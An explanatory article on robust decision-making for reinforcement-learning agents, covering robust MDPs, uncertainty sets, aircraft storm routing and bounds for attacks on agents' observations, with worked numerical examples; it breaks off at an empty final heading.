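# Agents that must stay safe under uncertain conditions and deliberate attack at once

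## Uncertain conditions, deliberate attackers and what a guarantee covers

Robust decision-making is the study of how an agent can keep performing acceptably when conditions turn out worse than its designers assumed. An agent here is any system that repeatedly acts on what it observes to meet a goal, such as an autopilot, a controller balancing a power grid, or a language model that answers mail and books travel. Operating conditions may differ from those in training because parts wear, the weather changes or the simulator was crude. Someone may also be trying to make the agent fail, perhaps by forging a sensor reading or planting an instruction in a web page.

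Researchers have mostly treated uncertain conditions and deliberate attacks separately, with different mathematics. A controller that provably tolerates a heavier load may have no protection against a forged sensor reading, and an image classifier made robust to maliciously altered pixels may still make mistakes in fog. An agent in open use can face both problems on the same day. Any promise about its safety then depends on what the existing guarantees cover, and stating that exactly requires a little formal mathematics.

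### Decisions in steps

Most of the work uses one model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The chance of each new state, called its transition probability, depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, so whoever defines the states must include in them everything about the past that still affects the future. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

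One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run out of power and somebody then has to rescue it, which gives a reward of −3.

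A policy is judged by its reward over the long run. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Harm is discounted in the same way, so a disaster a thousand steps away carries less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight. A high value therefore does not prove that a policy is safe in the distant future.

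If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can compute the best policy from them. If they are unknown, an agent can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to higher rewards. Much of this happens in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage. Both planners and simulators depend on a nominal model, a description of the world that is provisionally treated as exact. Any difference between this model and the true dynamics is called model error.

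Model error can change which action is best. Suppose the can-collecting robot finds two cans in an average search and receives one while waiting. If a low battery survives a search nine times in ten, searching has an expected immediate reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, which beats waiting. If an older battery survives only six times in ten, the expected reward falls to 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and waiting is better. A robot trained with the first battery will keep searching with the second. Distribution shift is the broader term for any change between the situations met in training and in use.

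### A floor and the set it stands on

A robust guarantee states that the value is at least v for every case in a given set, so both the set and v are part of the claim. When the cases are possible worlds, the set is called an uncertainty set, and an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such a set is called a robust MDP. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definitions. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over all transition models in the set, and the optimal robust policy is the one with the highest robust value. In favourable cases, the robust Bellman equation yields that policy step by step.

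Adding cases to the set can never raise v, so anyone can get a higher v by covering fewer cases. The value v is also a lower bound on expected return, so a policy with a guaranteed value of 5 may still have terrible individual runs in every world in the set, unless the guarantee is about something other than expected return, such as the probability of a crash.

The uncertainty set sometimes comes from engineering knowledge. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) gives the example of a controller that must stabilise aircraft of different shapes and masses in various atmospheric conditions. The set can also come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, describes putting confidence intervals around estimated transition probabilities and using the intervals as the set. The resulting guarantee has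 the same statistical confidence as the intervals, and fails if the true probabilities lie outside them. Some analysts instead use a small neighbourhood around the nominal model because it is convenient. Sniedovich insists in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on worst-case decision rules, that this choice needs an argument. Robustness near one guess about the world is local, and when the uncertainty is severe the neighbourhood may leave out most of what could happen.

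Good performance across many varied conditions does not guarantee a minimum level of performance in each one. In domain randomisation, trainers vary friction, mass or sensor noise at random and optimise the average result. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the technique has worked convincingly in applications, but it does not optimise the worst case, and a good average can hide poor performance in one part of the range. They also distinguish robustness, which requires a policy to keep performing well without further learning, from resilience, the ability to recover by further learning after conditions have changed.

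### Nature and the adversary

In this literature, nature is whatever sets the conditions an agent meets without aiming to make it fail, while an adversary chooses its moves to make the agent fail. It is often impossible to tell from a single event which of the two caused it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that a change in the relation between the true state and the observed one may come from an attack on the sensors, a mismatch between simulated and real sensing, or a broken part. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes both flawed sensing and malicious interference as observation uncertainty.

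Deliberate attacks differ from random faults in their timing. If an aircraft sensor fails at random once in a thousand readings, most failures will happen when little depends on the reading. An attacker who can falsify one reading in a thousand will choose one during landing, when an error is dangerous. A measured failure rate is therefore useful for estimating the risk from random faults but tells us little about the risk from an attacker.

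An adversary may also respond to what the agent does. An adaptive adversary studies the agent and its defences and adjusts the attack to them, so a test against older attacks can be out of date as soon as the defence becomes public. Natural conditions don't adjust to the agent in this way, and where they stay fixed, an agent with a memory can sometimes learn them. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the usual step-by-step equation fails in some robust MDPs because a controller could learn, through well-chosen actions, which bad world it is in.

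An agent can guarantee itself less reward when the opposing side sees its action first, and the difference can be calculated. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions, each leading to a reward of 50 or 100. A single unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9 is both the chance of 50 after the first action and the chance of 100 after the second, so a number that makes one action worse makes the other better. If the opposing side sets the number after seeing the action, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If the opposing side must set the number without seeing the action, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 by choosing between the actions with a fair coin. An attacker with access to an aircraft's flight computer might see the flight plan before acting, whereas the weather does not depend on the plan.

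The last difference is that an adversary may take over another player in the agent's environment and cause damage through legal moves. Both adversaries and uncertain conditions may disturb the dynamics, the observations or the actions. For example, in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary adds a bounded disturbance to every action the agent chooses. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists natural counterparts, such as actuator noise and limited power.

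These points of entry call for different defences. A false observation doesn't change the true state and does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, so a policy that acts similarly on similar observations has some protection. Altered dynamics do harm after the decision. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the agent then sees the true state correctly but still ends up in a bad state, and that acting similarly on similar observations guarantees nothing.

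A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, by how much, and what it knows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a powerful adversary that knows the policy and every defence in place, sees the true state at each step, and replaces the agent's observation with another to minimise long-run reward. It cannot alter the environment itself. Earlier attacks of this kind also had a budget, a maximum distance between the true and false observations, meant to keep the attack hard to notice. The threat model defines which attacks a guarantee covers, just as the uncertainty set defines which model errors a guarantee covers. A joint guarantee needs both, and has to hold when model error and attack occur together.

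### Treating nature as an opponent

Worst-case mathematics is designed to blur the distinction between uncertain conditions and deliberate attackers. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald brought the maximin rule into statistical decision theory. The rule ranks each option by its worst outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied this and rival criteria axiomatically. People still describe the problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and "nature" answers with the worst state in the allowed set.

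The minimum over a set of cases is the same whether the case is random, unknown or chosen by an attacker, and finding it requires no probabilities for the cases. A designer can therefore treat the weather as an opponent without believing it is hostile. This approach is also useful in training. Xu and colleagues note that many methods meant for natural uncertainty train a second agent to produce the disturbances. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs or situations chosen to make the current agent fail.

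The drawback is that all cases count equally, however unlikely. Sniedovich illustrates this with four options and ten scenarios. One option yields 3 in every scenario. The other three average about 450 but have worst payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, so the maximin rule selects the first option. Sniedovich answers the charge of conservatism by saying that the rule works as intended and that the lost payoff resembles an insurance premium. That seems fair, provided somebody has checked that the disaster is worth insuring against. When likelihoods are available, designers need not ignore them. Suilen and colleagues mention a drone whose operators hold historical weather records and could ask for a flight plan that is safe on 99 per cent of days instead of one that is safe in all recorded weather.

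This objection is much weaker when there is an adversary, because a case that was rare in the past may not stay rare if someone is looking for it and can cause it.

To keep the computation manageable, most worst-case models also allow the worst transition probabilities for each state and action independently of the others. Many let the probabilities change at every step, although in many applications the true probabilities are unknown but constant throughout a run. Zouitine and colleagues recall that, for policies without memory and under this independence, the changing and constant versions give the same optimal value. Allowing too wide a range of probabilities also does harm. Wang and colleagues warn that too weak an imagined opponent fails to cover shifts the agent will really face, while too strong a one makes the agent prepare for unrealistic situations. At the extreme, according to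 Schott and colleagues, a policy that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions at random.

Calling nature an opponent can also mislead by suggesting that a policy proved safe against "an adversary" is safe against any attacker. A guarantee over a set of transition probabilities covers a saboteur who loosens a bolt, if the set includes the resulting probabilities, but not one who forges the altimeter reading, because no model in the set includes false readings.

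### A river crossing

An invented example shows how the two threats combine. A traveller can stay at home, for a payoff of 1, or set out for the far side of a river. The traveller makes this choice before seeing the water gauge. At the river, the traveller can cross by a ford or a bridge. The ford has a payoff of 10 in low water and −40 in high water. The bridge has a payoff of 6 if it is sound and −10 if it fails. In the nominal model, the water is high with probability 0.1 and the bridge is certainly sound. The uncertainty set allows the probability of high water to be as high as 0.3 and the probability that the bridge is sound to be as low as 0.5. In the threat model, an adversary sees the true water level and can make the gauge show either reading, but cannot alter the river or the bridge.

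One plan is to follow the gauge, taking the ford when it reads low and the bridge when it reads high. Under nominal conditions, this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Under the worst natural conditions, the bridge has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4. Under nominal conditions with a falsified gauge, the traveller takes the bridge in low water and the ford in high water, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−40) = 1.4. Under the worst natural conditions with a falsified gauge, it is worth 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−40) = −13.4.

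| Plan | Nominal | Nature only | Tampering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the gauge | 9.6 | 6.4 | 1.4 | −13.4 |
| Always take the bridge | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who worries only about nature recommends following the gauge, which keeps 6.4 in the worst conditions. An analyst who worries only about tampering recommends the bridge, since a plan that ignores the gauge loses nothing when the gauge is false. Each is right about the question asked. Under both threats the first plan is worth −13.4 and the second −2, and the best choice is to stay at home, which neither analyst would have picked. (Always taking the ford, at 5 without model error and −5 with it, is never best. Tossing a coin at the river does not rescue the journey either.)

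Whether the traveller should stay at home depends on the limits of the set. If an inspection showed that the bridge was sound with probability at least 0.7, always taking it would be worth at least 1.2 with or without tampering, and the traveller should go. The break-even probability is 11/16, or about 0.69. Likelihoods could also change the decision. A traveller who thought the bridge had less than a five-in-eight chance of being weakened, and otherwise trusted the nominal model, would expect more than 1 from always taking it.

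The losses are not additive either. For the traveller who follows the gauge, bad conditions alone cause a loss of 3.2 and tampering alone causes 8.2, for a total of 11.4. Both at once cause a loss of 23.0, because each threat makes the other more harmful. A false "high" reading sends the traveller from the ford to the bridge, for a loss of 4 when the bridge is sound and 12 when it is doubtful. A false "low" reading sends the traveller into deep water, which is three times as common in bad conditions. Tampering therefore adds a loss of 19.8 in the bad world, compared with 8.2 in the nominal one. Measuring each threat separately and adding the results would give only about half the true damage.

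Against a weaker adversary, the best plan depends on both what the adversary knows and how often it can act. Suppose conditions are at their worst and the adversary can reverse the gauge on only some crossings. If it must choose those crossings without seeing the river, it has to reverse more than 27 per cent of the readings before staying at home becomes the better plan. If it sees the river first and strikes only in high water, a little over 14 per cent is enough.

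## Routing aircraft around storms when the odds are uncertain

In the river example, the chance of high water was at most 0.3 by assumption. Real planners have to get such limits from records. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, two engineers at Berkeley, ran into this problem in the early 2000s while studying air traffic delays, and their solution became one of the foundations of work on robust MDPs.

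Weather caused about 80 per cent of US air traffic delay in June 2000 and June 2001, according to *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong. Traffic managers chose routes three to four hours ahead and treated any area with a predicted storm as closed, even though the forecasts were unreliable. The forecasts had a detection probability of 28 per cent and a false alarm rate of 75 per cent, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration wanted a detection probability of at least 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of at most 20 per cent. On some days, large areas of usable airspace went unused.

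Nilim and colleagues proposed letting the aircraft head towards the area that might be stormy and decide on the way. Weather updates arrive every 15 minutes, and at each one the planner picks the next point to fly to. The state is the aircraft's position and a list of which zones currently have a storm. The solution is therefore a policy that gives a move for every storm situation the aircraft might meet, rather than a single path. Ten zones already give 1,024 storm situations, and the method becomes impractical much beyond that.

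### One storm on a 360-mile flight

The test case was a flight of 360 nautical miles at 480 knots, which would take 45 minutes without a detour. A zone where storms could occur, 8 miles deep and 384 miles wide, lay across the route a little before halfway. Over each 15-minute period, an existing storm persisted with probability 0.8, and a new one appeared in a clear zone with probability 0.25. Each probability was based on 100 past transitions.

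Avoiding the storm zone made the trip 51.5 per cent longer. With exactly known storm probabilities, ordinary dynamic programming cut the expected delay to 8.02 per cent. When the probabilities could be wrong, the ordinary method's delay rose to at least 25.1 per cent, and the robust method's delay was almost 10 per cent lower. The robust method took 8.32 seconds to run, compared with 3.83 seconds for the ordinary one.

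These figures come from a simulation with one aircraft and one storm zone that never moves. Most of the gain seems to have come from waiting for information, since even the ordinary policy with wrong probabilities could halve the delay of the traditional approach. Robustness added a smaller improvement with little downside.

The uncertainty set contains every table of probabilities pᵢⱼ that makes the recorded counts nearly as likely as the best-fitting table does. Formally, a table belongs to the set when Σ Nᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ ≥ β, where Nᵢⱼ is the number of times storm situation i was followed by situation j. The planner chooses β for a desired confidence level, such as 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the standard statistical approximation applied to the counts above gives a range of about 0.69 to 0.89 for the chance that a storm persists, and about 0.16 to 0.36 for the chance that one appears.

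### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the allowed probabilities:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities that nature may use there. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the solution is the best value any policy can guarantee. In the aircraft problem, the planner minimises distance while nature maximises it, and the calculation runs backwards from the destination.

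A small example shows how to calculate the inner minimum. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 4 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its expected value is 7.2. Suppose also that each probability could be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, as long as they still add up to 1. Suilen and colleagues' procedure for this kind of set starts with every probability at its lower limit, here 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The worst state gets 0.2, its upper limit, and the next worst gets the remaining 0.1, which brings it back to 0.3. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they lower the expected value to 6.2. If another action offers a certain 6.5, a robust planner chooses it, while an ordinary planner rejects it because it compares 6.5 with the nominal 7.2.

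Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against such separate intervals when the probabilities are estimated from data, because intervals describe statistical error poorly and can make the policy needlessly cautious. They reduced the inner minimum for their likelihood sets to a search over a single number, so robustness adds little computing time.

Iyengar (2002) independently arrived at the same equation in *Robust dynamic programming*. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the sets fitted to data, but objects that in their first report they neither proved that the equation gives the robust value nor stated the condition it depends on. Both lines of work were published in journals in 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui's as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

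### Rectangularity and its price

The condition is the usual assumption that the probabilities for each state and action can be chosen separately, which splits the search for the worst case into many small problems like the one above. Iyengar called this rectangularity, a term he took from economics. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that without any such separation, even finding the guaranteed value of one given policy is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

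The separation also lets the worst-case chance of a storm persisting differ for each aircraft position and move, although the real chance depends on neither. The way Nilim and colleagues fit the set enlarges it further. Their likelihood region limits the total misfit to the records across all storm situations. To make the set rectangular, they give each situation its own limit, so every situation can use the whole allowance at once.

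Iyengar shows the effect with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 of them blue. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix. But a rectangular model allows one mix for the first announcement and another for the second. The chance that the ball is not green falls to 1/2 if there are 15 blue balls, and the chance that a ball known not to be green is red falls to 0.4 if there are 45. A robust planner multiplies the two and values the bet as if it won with probability 0.2, although the true probability is known to be 1/3.

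Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop and collect a reward. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy in the nominal model, but their worst-case reward was more than two and a half times as large. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few states. The trade-off looks worthwhile, although Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary.

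The guarantee can also depend on whether the probabilities stay constant or may change at every step. Suppose a route works only if a storm lasts another 15 minutes and then clears. If the chance of the storm persisting is a fixed number between 0.69 and 0.89, the lowest probability of that sequence is 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. If the chance can change between steps, the lowest probability is 0.69 × 0.11, or about 0.08. Iyengar suggests using the time scale to decide which assumption fits. On a road network, conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, whereas a data network sends traffic through the same node again long before its underlying delays have shifted.

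Probabilities are much easier to estimate from repeated observations if they are constant than if they may change each time, but planning is much harder when they are assumed constant. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore fit the set of possible probabilities as if they were constant and then plan as if they could change. The resulting guarantee still holds for constant probabilities but is more cautious than necessary. With discounted rewards, the excess caution shrinks as the horizon grows and disappears when the horizon is infinite.

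Wang and colleagues examined 36 combinations of what the agent and nature can remember and how nature's choices are linked. The robust Bellman equation held in every case where nature chooses separately for each state and action. It failed only in some cases where nature's choices for different actions in the same state are linked.

### Learning without a known set

The planners above know the set before they start, but the agent in Wang and Zou's *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) does not need to. It learns from a single run in a simulator whose probabilities it does not know, and it guards against the possibility that, with probability R, the next state could be any state. The inner minimum then simplifies to (1 − R) times the value of the next state just observed, plus R times the lowest value of any state. The agent uses a robust form of Q-learning,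 a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Wang and Zou proved that the robust form converges to the optimal robust values and needs about as much data as the ordinary form.

The agents trained in simulators of two small benchmark tasks, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole on a cart. The simulators sometimes moved the agent to a random state. When tested without these disturbances, the robust agents earned much more reward than ordinary ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of disturbance in training. The robust method also outperformed training against an opponent on a simulated taxi task.

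The proof assumes that the agent's exploration visits every state and action often enough. Lu, Zhong and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024, revised July 2026) and found a basic obstacle. States that the agent cannot reach in training may be common in use, and exploring the training environment cannot show it how to act in them. For any learning algorithm, they can construct a problem in which its average shortfall per episode never goes away.

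Learning becomes feasible again if the worst state has a robust value of zero, for example because failure ends the task and no reward is ever negative. The worst that can happen is then a move to a state whose value is already known. Lu and colleagues give what they believe is the first algorithm for this case with a proven limit on the number of training episodes. A larger uncertainty set can reduce the number of episodes needed. With 100 steps per episode and a set that allows a tenth of the probability to shift, the limit is about a tenth of that for ordinary reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues apply the algorithm to ordering stock when demand differs from the demand in training, and extend it to games.

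By 2026 the theory covered learning by trial and error, but mainly for problems small enough to list every state in a table. For larger problems, Wang and Zou could prove only that their method for evaluating a given policy converges, not necessarily to the right answer. Planning with a known set is more mature, and Suilen and colleagues note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm, which verify probabilistic systems, include it.

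### Confidence and attack

If analysts repeatedly collected 100 transitions from the same storm process and built a 95 per cent confidence region each time, about 95 per cent of the regions would contain the true probabilities. This assumes that future storms follow the same process as the recorded ones, so a change of season may be enough to invalidate it. Unlike a thunderstorm, congestion on a data network link can be caused deliberately. The percentage is meaningless against an attacker, who does not act according to fixed probabilities and may not have been active when the records were made.

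More data may leave an agent less protected against attack. With 10,000 recorded transitions instead of 100, and 80 per cent of storms persisting in both cases, the allowed range shrinks from 0.69–0.89 to about 0.79–0.81. The narrower range is right for estimation error, but the extra data does not make the attacker any weaker.

The designer could enlarge the set to cover an attacker, which works if someone knows how far the attacker can move the probabilities. Wang and Zou's set can serve as a threat model in which an attacker gains control of the next state with probability R at each step. But the size of the set must then be based on knowledge of the attacker, and the label "95 per cent" no longer applies.

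Robust planning can be very conservative. In the three-state example, widening the allowed error from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the guaranteed value from 6.2 to 5.2, and widening it to 0.3 lowers it to 4.2. At that width, a robust planner would prefer a certain 4.5 to an action worth 7.2 in the nominal model. Rectangularity makes the plan more conservative over a long task, because it allows the worst case to occur at every step. If the set allows a 10 per cent chance of a takeover per step, the agent has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten steps untouched in the worst case. Against an attacker who could make only one attempt, that chance would be 90 per cent, but a rectangular set cannot represent this limit unless the designer adds the number of remaining attempts to the state.

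Even a much larger set of transition probabilities would not account for false readings. Nilim and colleagues assume that the pilot knows exactly which zones within 15 minutes' flight contain a storm, so the aircraft would fly into a stormy zone if a forged weather display showed it as clear.

Robust versions of partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives only observations related to the state, can in principle include false readings, but they are far harder to solve. Suilen and colleagues point out that finding the best policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable for partially observable MDPs even when all the probabilities are known, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

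## Agents whose sensors are tampered with

A forged weather display changes what the pilot believes but not the storm or the aircraft. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of attack as a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an added set B(s) for every true state s, which contains the states an adversary may show the agent instead. The adversary picks a state ŝ from B(s), and the agent chooses its action as if ŝ were true, but the environment still moves on from s with its usual probabilities. For instance, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position may plan a route that is sensible from that position and hit a wall.

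B(s) usually contains only states close to s, such as all readings within a certain error. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

A robust MDP cannot represent an attack on an agent's sensors, because its agent always sees the true state. A partially observable MDP does not fit either, because it gives each false reading a fixed probability, while an adversary picks the most harmful one.

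### The worst attack and the best reply

For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst possible attack satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The false state ŝ enters the equation only through the policy, while rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. The equation holds because, to the adversary, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the false states it can show, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. By standard MDP theory, a worst attack exists and can be deterministic, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to that attack's value.

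Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst attack changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay in its current state or move on to the next. It gets a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and no reward otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best ordinary policy moves on from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. This policy has a value of 100 from any starting state.

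Suppose the adversary can show the agent any state. It shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The agent stays where it should move and moves where it should stay, so it never earns any reward. The table gives the value of four policies, each under the attack that is worst for it.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
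| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so false observations cannot affect it. The five remaining deterministic policies all earn 0, so no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-tossing policy from every state. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any given random one.

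The example also has no optimal policy, if optimal means best from every state at once. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move on after some observation. The adversary can then show that observation in states 2 and 3 and make the agent leave them.

This theorem covers only policies without memory, and a designer may not need a policy that is best from every starting state. If runs begin equally often in each state, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin averages 50, so the designer can still rank the two policies.

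*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) disputes how often the problem arises in practice. Its consistency assumption requires the true state and every false state the attacker may show the agent to have the same best action. Under this assumption, the policy that is best without an attack is also a deterministic optimal robust policy. On this account, agents fail under attack because their neural networks approximate that policy badly. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to methods that learn a policy directly.

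The assumption is plausible for faint noise on a video game screen, since the picture still shows the same scene. It fails in the three-state ring, and it would fail for the false river gauge or a forged meter reading on a power grid, because the false observation is a valid observation of a different situation.

### What an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed false observation can cause in any state. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If a false reading changes the probability of braking from 0.70 to 0.68 and the only other action is to accelerate, the distance is 0.02. The value lost to the worst attack is then at most αD, where

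α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × (largest absolute reward)

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100, the highest possible value, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. For the best ordinary policy in the ring, D is 1 and the bound on the loss is 19,802. For the coin, D is 0 and the bound correctly gives no loss.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training, because it suggests that the policy should act similarly on similar observations. At each state the agent visits in training, Zhang and colleagues search B(s) for the false observation that changes the action probabilities most, and penalize that change in the training objective. For a robot that adds random noise to a mean action, the penalty grows with the square of the shift in the mean. For a game-playing agent that scores every action and takes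 the best, the penalty applies whenever the false observation brings another action's score above, or too close to, the score of the original best action.

The search over B(s) is difficult because the policy is a neural network. One version searches for the worst observation with noisy gradient steps. The other uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on how far the network's output can move, and minimises that bound. The theorem uses the largest change over all states, but training adds up the changes over visited states only, so a low penalty does not prove that D is small.

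The experiments used simulated walking robots and Atari games. The robots learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. An ordinary one-legged Hopper scored 3,168 without attack. Random noise of the permitted size reduced its score by 8 per cent, to 2,915, while the strongest attack of the same size reduced it by 77 per cent, to 734. With the penalty and gradient search, the Hopper scored 3,523 without attack and 1,403 at worst. The gain was much larger for the Humanoid, whose worst score rose from 884 to 6,074. Simply training PPO on attacked observations worked badly. When half the training steps were under attack, the Hopper scored only 174 even in undisturbed tests.

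In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21, and a proof using convex relaxation showed that no permitted attack could have changed its action in any frame of the test games. In RoadRunner, the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of the actions, although the attacks in the test did not lower the score.

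### When the model is wrong too

The limit αD still holds if the world differs from the nominal model, because α depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, and D only on the policy and the permitted false observations. If a robot's joints have more friction than the simulator assumed, an attack still lowers the value by at most αD. But the designer subtracts this loss from an estimate of the value without attack, and that estimate comes from the nominal model and may be too high.

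A standard result called the simulation lemma limits that second error. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, it compares the value of one policy in two worlds. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both, and the model misplaces at most a share m of the next-state probability at each step. The two values then differ by at most γm/(1 − γ)². Combining this with the attack bound gives a joint guarantee:

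value in the real world under attack ≥ nominal value − γm/(1 − γ)² − αD

When γ = 0.99 and the model error is 1 per cent, the guarantee is practically useless. The middle term is then 99, so even a policy with the maximum nominal value of 100 is guaranteed a value of only 1, and an attack that moves the action probabilities by 0.00005 could remove that.

Lobel and Parr point out that the lemma's bound is loose partly because the usual proof adds a new error at every step, so the total misplaced probability can exceed 1. They instead track how much the two worlds' state distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − m)ᵗ after t steps. For the same 1 per cent error, this lowers the bound on the loss from 99 to 49.7, and they prove that no smaller bound is possible.

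Their argument extends to attacks as well. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, observe that an attack on observations amounts to replacing the agent's policy with another one. The attacked policy's action probabilities overlap with the original ones by at least 1 − D, so the state distributions keep at least (1 − D)(1 − m) of their overlap at each step. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a policy with a nominal value of 100 is still worth at least

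(1 − D) / (1 − γ(1 − D)(1 − m))

| Model error m and action change D | Guarantee from the standard bounds | Guarantee from the overlap argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent each | 70.3 | 83.4 |
| 1 per cent each | none | 33.3 |
| 5 per cent each | none | 8.9 |

The last column cannot be improved, as the example of a simple machine shows. The machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and in the nominal model it runs forever. In the real world, it breaks down with probability m after each step, and false readings make its operator switch it off permanently with probability D before each step. Its value then exactly equals the formula above. When m and D are both 1 per cent, breakdowns alone reduce the value by 49.7 and false readings alone by 50.3, but together they reduce it by only 66.7, because the machine can stop only once. In the river crossing, the combined loss was larger than the sum,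 so adding losses measured separately can either overestimate or underestimate the combined loss.

These figures assume that D is small, but for a deterministic policy D is either 0 or 1. The proof for Pong shows the favourable case, in which no permitted attack changes any action. Engineers can repeat that check in a changed world, since it needs only the network and the observation, but the agent will meet new frames there and the check may fail on some of them.

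Natural changes in the picture can also fall outside B(s). Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari screens in simple ways that didn't depend on the agent's policy, such as changing the brightness, blurring the image or rotating it slightly. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees cut the score by 99.7 per cent, slightly more than a tailored attack did. Agents with state-of-the-art adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these changes. A small rotation moves many edges on the screen and can change individual pixels by far more than 1/255, so there is no reason to expect training against faint noise to protect against it.

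### Attackers that learn

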